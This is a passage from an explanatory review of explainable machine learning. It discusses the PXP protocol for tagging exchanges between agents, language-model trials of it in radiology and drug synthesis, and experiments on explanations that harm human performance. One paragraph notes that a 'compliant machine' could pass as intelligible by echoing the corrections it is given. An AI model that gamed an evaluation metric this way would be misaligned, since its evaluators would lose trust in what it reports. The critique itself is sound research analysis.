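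Schmid and Finzel combine neural and symbolic learning to support decisions about medical images. Baskar and colleagues conjecture that such systems can make use of human refutations. They also examined logs from ACUITY, a tool by Ray and Moyle that learns rules for detecting cyber-attacks. An expert can respond to a proposed rule by giving a counterexample or adding a constraint. In the two sessions they describe, the expert objected and the system revised its rule. The logs record these revisions, but not whether the tool detected more attacks afterwards.

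*Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability* (Mileo, 2023) proposes a longer process, in which researchers would extract graphs and rules from a trained network, check them against existing knowledge and use them to explain the network to experts. The experts would add, remove or change rules, and the researchers would build the result into an untrained network. The proposal is conceptual, and it has the same problem as proxies. If an extracted rule misdescribes the old network, the expert may correct a mistake that the network never made.

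Knowledge that people supply in advance has produced measured gains. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera cite experiments on drug design in which researchers gave networks the definitions of about 100 chemical relations. An ordinary network improved on 71 of 73 datasets and got worse on 2. A graph neural network improved on 63, stayed the same on 9 and got worse on 1. In an older study of toxicology, two symbolic systems received the same definitions in several batches. The second batch made one system more accurate and the other less accurate, so even good information may not help every recipient.

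No one in these experiments objected to an explanation. To measure the effect of objections, researchers could train two copies of a network on the same number of new examples and use the experts' objections to choose or alter the examples for only one copy.

### The PXP protocol

Baskar and colleagues designed the PXP protocol, short for "predict and explain", to record exchanges between two agents, such as a clinician and a machine. For a given case, the agents take turns sending each other an answer and a reason. After the opening message, each reply carries a tag that depends on how the sender's own answer and reason compare with those it received:

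| | Agrees with the reason | Disagrees with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| **Different answer** | Revise or refute | Reject |

In the two mixed cases, the agent sends "revise" if it can change its own model to remove the disagreement, and "refute" if it can't. A "refute" message includes the sender's own answer and reason but doesn't have to include a counterexample, so it is weaker than refutation as defined earlier.

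The tags determine whether an exchange, or session, counts as intelligible:

- A session is *one-way intelligible* for an agent if that agent sends at least one "ratify" or "revise" and never sends "reject".
- It is *two-way intelligible* if this holds for both agents.
- A machine is *strongly intelligible* for a person if every session between them is one-way intelligible for that person.
- It is *ultra-strongly intelligible* if, in addition, the person sends "revise" at least once.

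The last two names recall Michie's grades of machine learning, but Michie counted learning as ultra-strong only if it improved people's performance. PXP requires only that a person change her model to agree with the machine. Baskar and colleagues connect the two by explicitly assuming that such a change improves her performance. The assumption is false if the machine's explanation has led her to a wrong answer, but the tags are the same as when the answer is right.

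They do prove that if one agent already knows the oracle's answer to a case, and the two agents share a consistent standard for when answers match, then any answer the agents agree on will be correct. But a clinician who asks for advice usually doesn't have a biopsy result yet, so this guarantee wouldn't apply.

### Three verdicts on the same X-rays

The 2022 axiom about refutation and the 2023 protocol lead to opposite conclusions about the 30 X-rays. Under the axiom, the 13 explanations that the radiologist faulted were intelligible to him, but the axiom doesn't settle whether the other 17 were. Baskar and colleagues later recoded his judgements as 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections. Under the protocol, only the 17 sessions with ratifications are one-way intelligible for him. If we apply all six axioms to the recoded judgements, both ratifications and refutations count as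 evidence of intelligibility, for a total of 28 sessions.

These verdicts don't contradict the proof that links the protocol to the axioms, because it shows an implication but not its converse. If a session is one-way intelligible for a person, then she has confirmed an explanation or, given the assumption about performance, improved because of one. The proof doesn't use the axiom about refutation.

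The protocol's caution about bare refutations is reasonable, but the radiologist's comment about the upper right lung shows that he almost certainly understood the tool's explanation. The protocol doesn't take into account the content of his comment, and would treat a confused objection the same way. If the tool had been able to revise its explanation and he had then ratified the new one, the same comment would have been part of an intelligible session. One-way intelligibility for a person therefore depends partly on what the machine does next. That makes it a reasonable measure of successful collaboration, but not of whether the person understood a particular message.

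A "ratify" tag is no better evidence of understanding, because the machine would count as strongly intelligible to someone who accepted every explanation without reading it.

The recoding also departs from the protocol's table. The radiologist thought that five predictions were wrong and their explanations inadequate, and the table would count all five as rejections. Baskar and colleagues count only two, because they treat every incomplete explanation as refuted, regardless of what he thought of the prediction. This does not change the 17 ratifications.

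### Trials with language models

Srinivasan, Bania and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation and Application of an Intelligibility Protocol for Interaction with an LLM*, turned PXP into a working program. The program alternates turns between a language model and a second agent and stores their messages in a shared database. They limited each session to ten messages and let the agents send "reject" only after a minimum number.

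In one trial, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 20 X-rays, four for each of five conditions, and explained its diagnoses. The "human" agent was a collection of diagnoses and reports written by radiologists, so no person took part in the sessions. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the explanations agreed with the reports. The researchers ran this trial five times.

In the other trial, Claude 3 Opus proposed ways to synthesise 20 approved drug molecules. One of the paper's authors, a chemist, assessed the proposals in a single run. The table gives the number of sessions out of 20, with medians for the X-rays. In this paper, a session is strong for an agent if all the agent's replies are "ratify" or "revise", and ultra-strong if at least one of them is "revise".

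| Sessions | X-rays: reports | X-rays: model | Molecules: chemist | Molecules: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way intelligible | 16 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Strong | 13 | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| Ultra-strong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

In addition, 16 of the X-ray sessions and 18 of the molecule sessions were two-way intelligible.

The chemist and the model agreed almost at once on 11 molecules, and on 7 more after some refutations and revisions. The model's seven ultra-strong sessions show that it changed its proposals in response to the chemist. No session was ultra-strong for the chemist. No session could be ultra-strong for the radiologists' reports, because they were a fixed collection that couldn't be revised.

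A revision by the model is weak evidence that it understood the objection. A sample prompt for the X-rays includes feedback that the model's diagnosis and explanation are both wrong, followed by the correct explanation. A model could produce an acceptable revision by repeating that explanation. Baskar and colleagues had described such a "compliant machine", whose sessions count as two-way intelligible. Srinivasan and colleagues say that their trials concern intelligibility, and leave accuracy and the quality of explanations for later work.

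The automated judge was also inconsistent. In one session, it classified the model's explanation as disagreeing with the radiologist's report. The model kept its explanation, and the judge then classified the two as agreeing. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that slight differences in the model's wording, or the longer context, changed the verdict. The protocol recorded this change as a ratification, although the same reversal by a person would worry us.

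*A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) describes PXP as experimentally validated in radiology and drug synthesis. The trials show that researchers can run the protocol and count its tags. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes PXP's goal as capturing and measuring mutual understanding, which would require a separate test of what each side understood. The chemist could give the model a new molecule to which the same objection applies and see whether it avoids the mistake without being told.

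### When a correct explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested people in this way in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Participants played noughts and crosses or a disguised version called the Island Game, which players win by controlling all three territories of an island or three instances of the same resource. The disguise makes the lines of the original game harder to recognise, so fewer people should already know how to play perfectly.

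The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, five each that they could win in one, two or three moves.
2. They practised on nine positions and learned which moves were right. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned.
3. Everyone chose moves in 15 rotated or flipped versions of the first positions.

Ai and colleagues define the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who studied it minus the accuracy of people who learned from the examples alone. They call a positive effect beneficial and a negative one harmful.

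In these rules, a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player should create two pairs and leave the opponent none. The opponent can then block only one. To win in three, she should create exactly one pair and make sure she can still win in two moves after the opponent's reply.

Some of these explanations helped people perform significantly better than those who learned alone, and others made people perform significantly worse. The learned rules were a sound strategy, so the harm didn't come from false advice. Ai and colleagues explain the difference with a "cognitive window", two conditions that an explanation must meet to be helpful.

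One condition limits how many possible rules a learner has to search through. Suppose a set of rules has n clauses, built from m templates with at most j conditions each and from p basic terms. The number of possible sets is then

mⁿ · p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

With four templates, at most two conditions and five terms, there are 500 possibilities for one clause, 250,000 for two and 125 million for three. Ai and colleagues conjecture that an explanation is harmful once the number of possibilities exceeds what a particular group of people can handle. The formula doesn't give that limit, so they have to find it by experiment.

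The other condition is that applying the rule must take less mental effort than working out the answer from the game's basic rules. The idea of a pair helps because a player can count pairs instead of imagining every reply. Without such a shortcut, an explanation should not help.

A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), found that people learned better when the concepts came in order of increasing complexity. Whether the same material helps may therefore depend on how it is presented.

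These experiments didn't ask people to find mistakes in the rules. But if a correct rule can be too hard for people to use, an incorrect one of the same length will probably be hard to refute, because people have to apply the rule to a case and see that the result is wrong to find a counterexample.

### Accepting wrong advice

People may not check even a short, readable reason. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera cite experimental evidence of automation bias, in which specialists fail to override a machine's errors. They acknowledge that this is a problem for the approach behind PEIRS, which assumes that people can always refute the machine correctly. Ai and colleagues likewise mention warnings in other studies that people may rely too heavily on explanations from inaccurate systems. Careful readers can test a definite reason, but busy readers may assume that someone has already tested it.

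PXP can't distinguish this failure from success. A clinician who accepts the machine's wrong diagnosis sends "ratify", and one who replaces her own correct diagnosis with it sends "revise". Both tags count towards intelligibility, and the second can make the machine ultra-strongly intelligible.

A better test would use problems where researchers know which explanations are wrong. The compositional relational machine for illegal chess positions would be a good source of faulty explanations, once researchers set aside those that are only narrower than the accepted ones. They could then show chess players both faulty and sound explanations, and count how many faulty ones the players catch and how many sound ones they reject. To test whether explanations make people more willing to accept wrong answers, researchers would also have to include some wrong answers and give a second group of players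 the answers without explanations.
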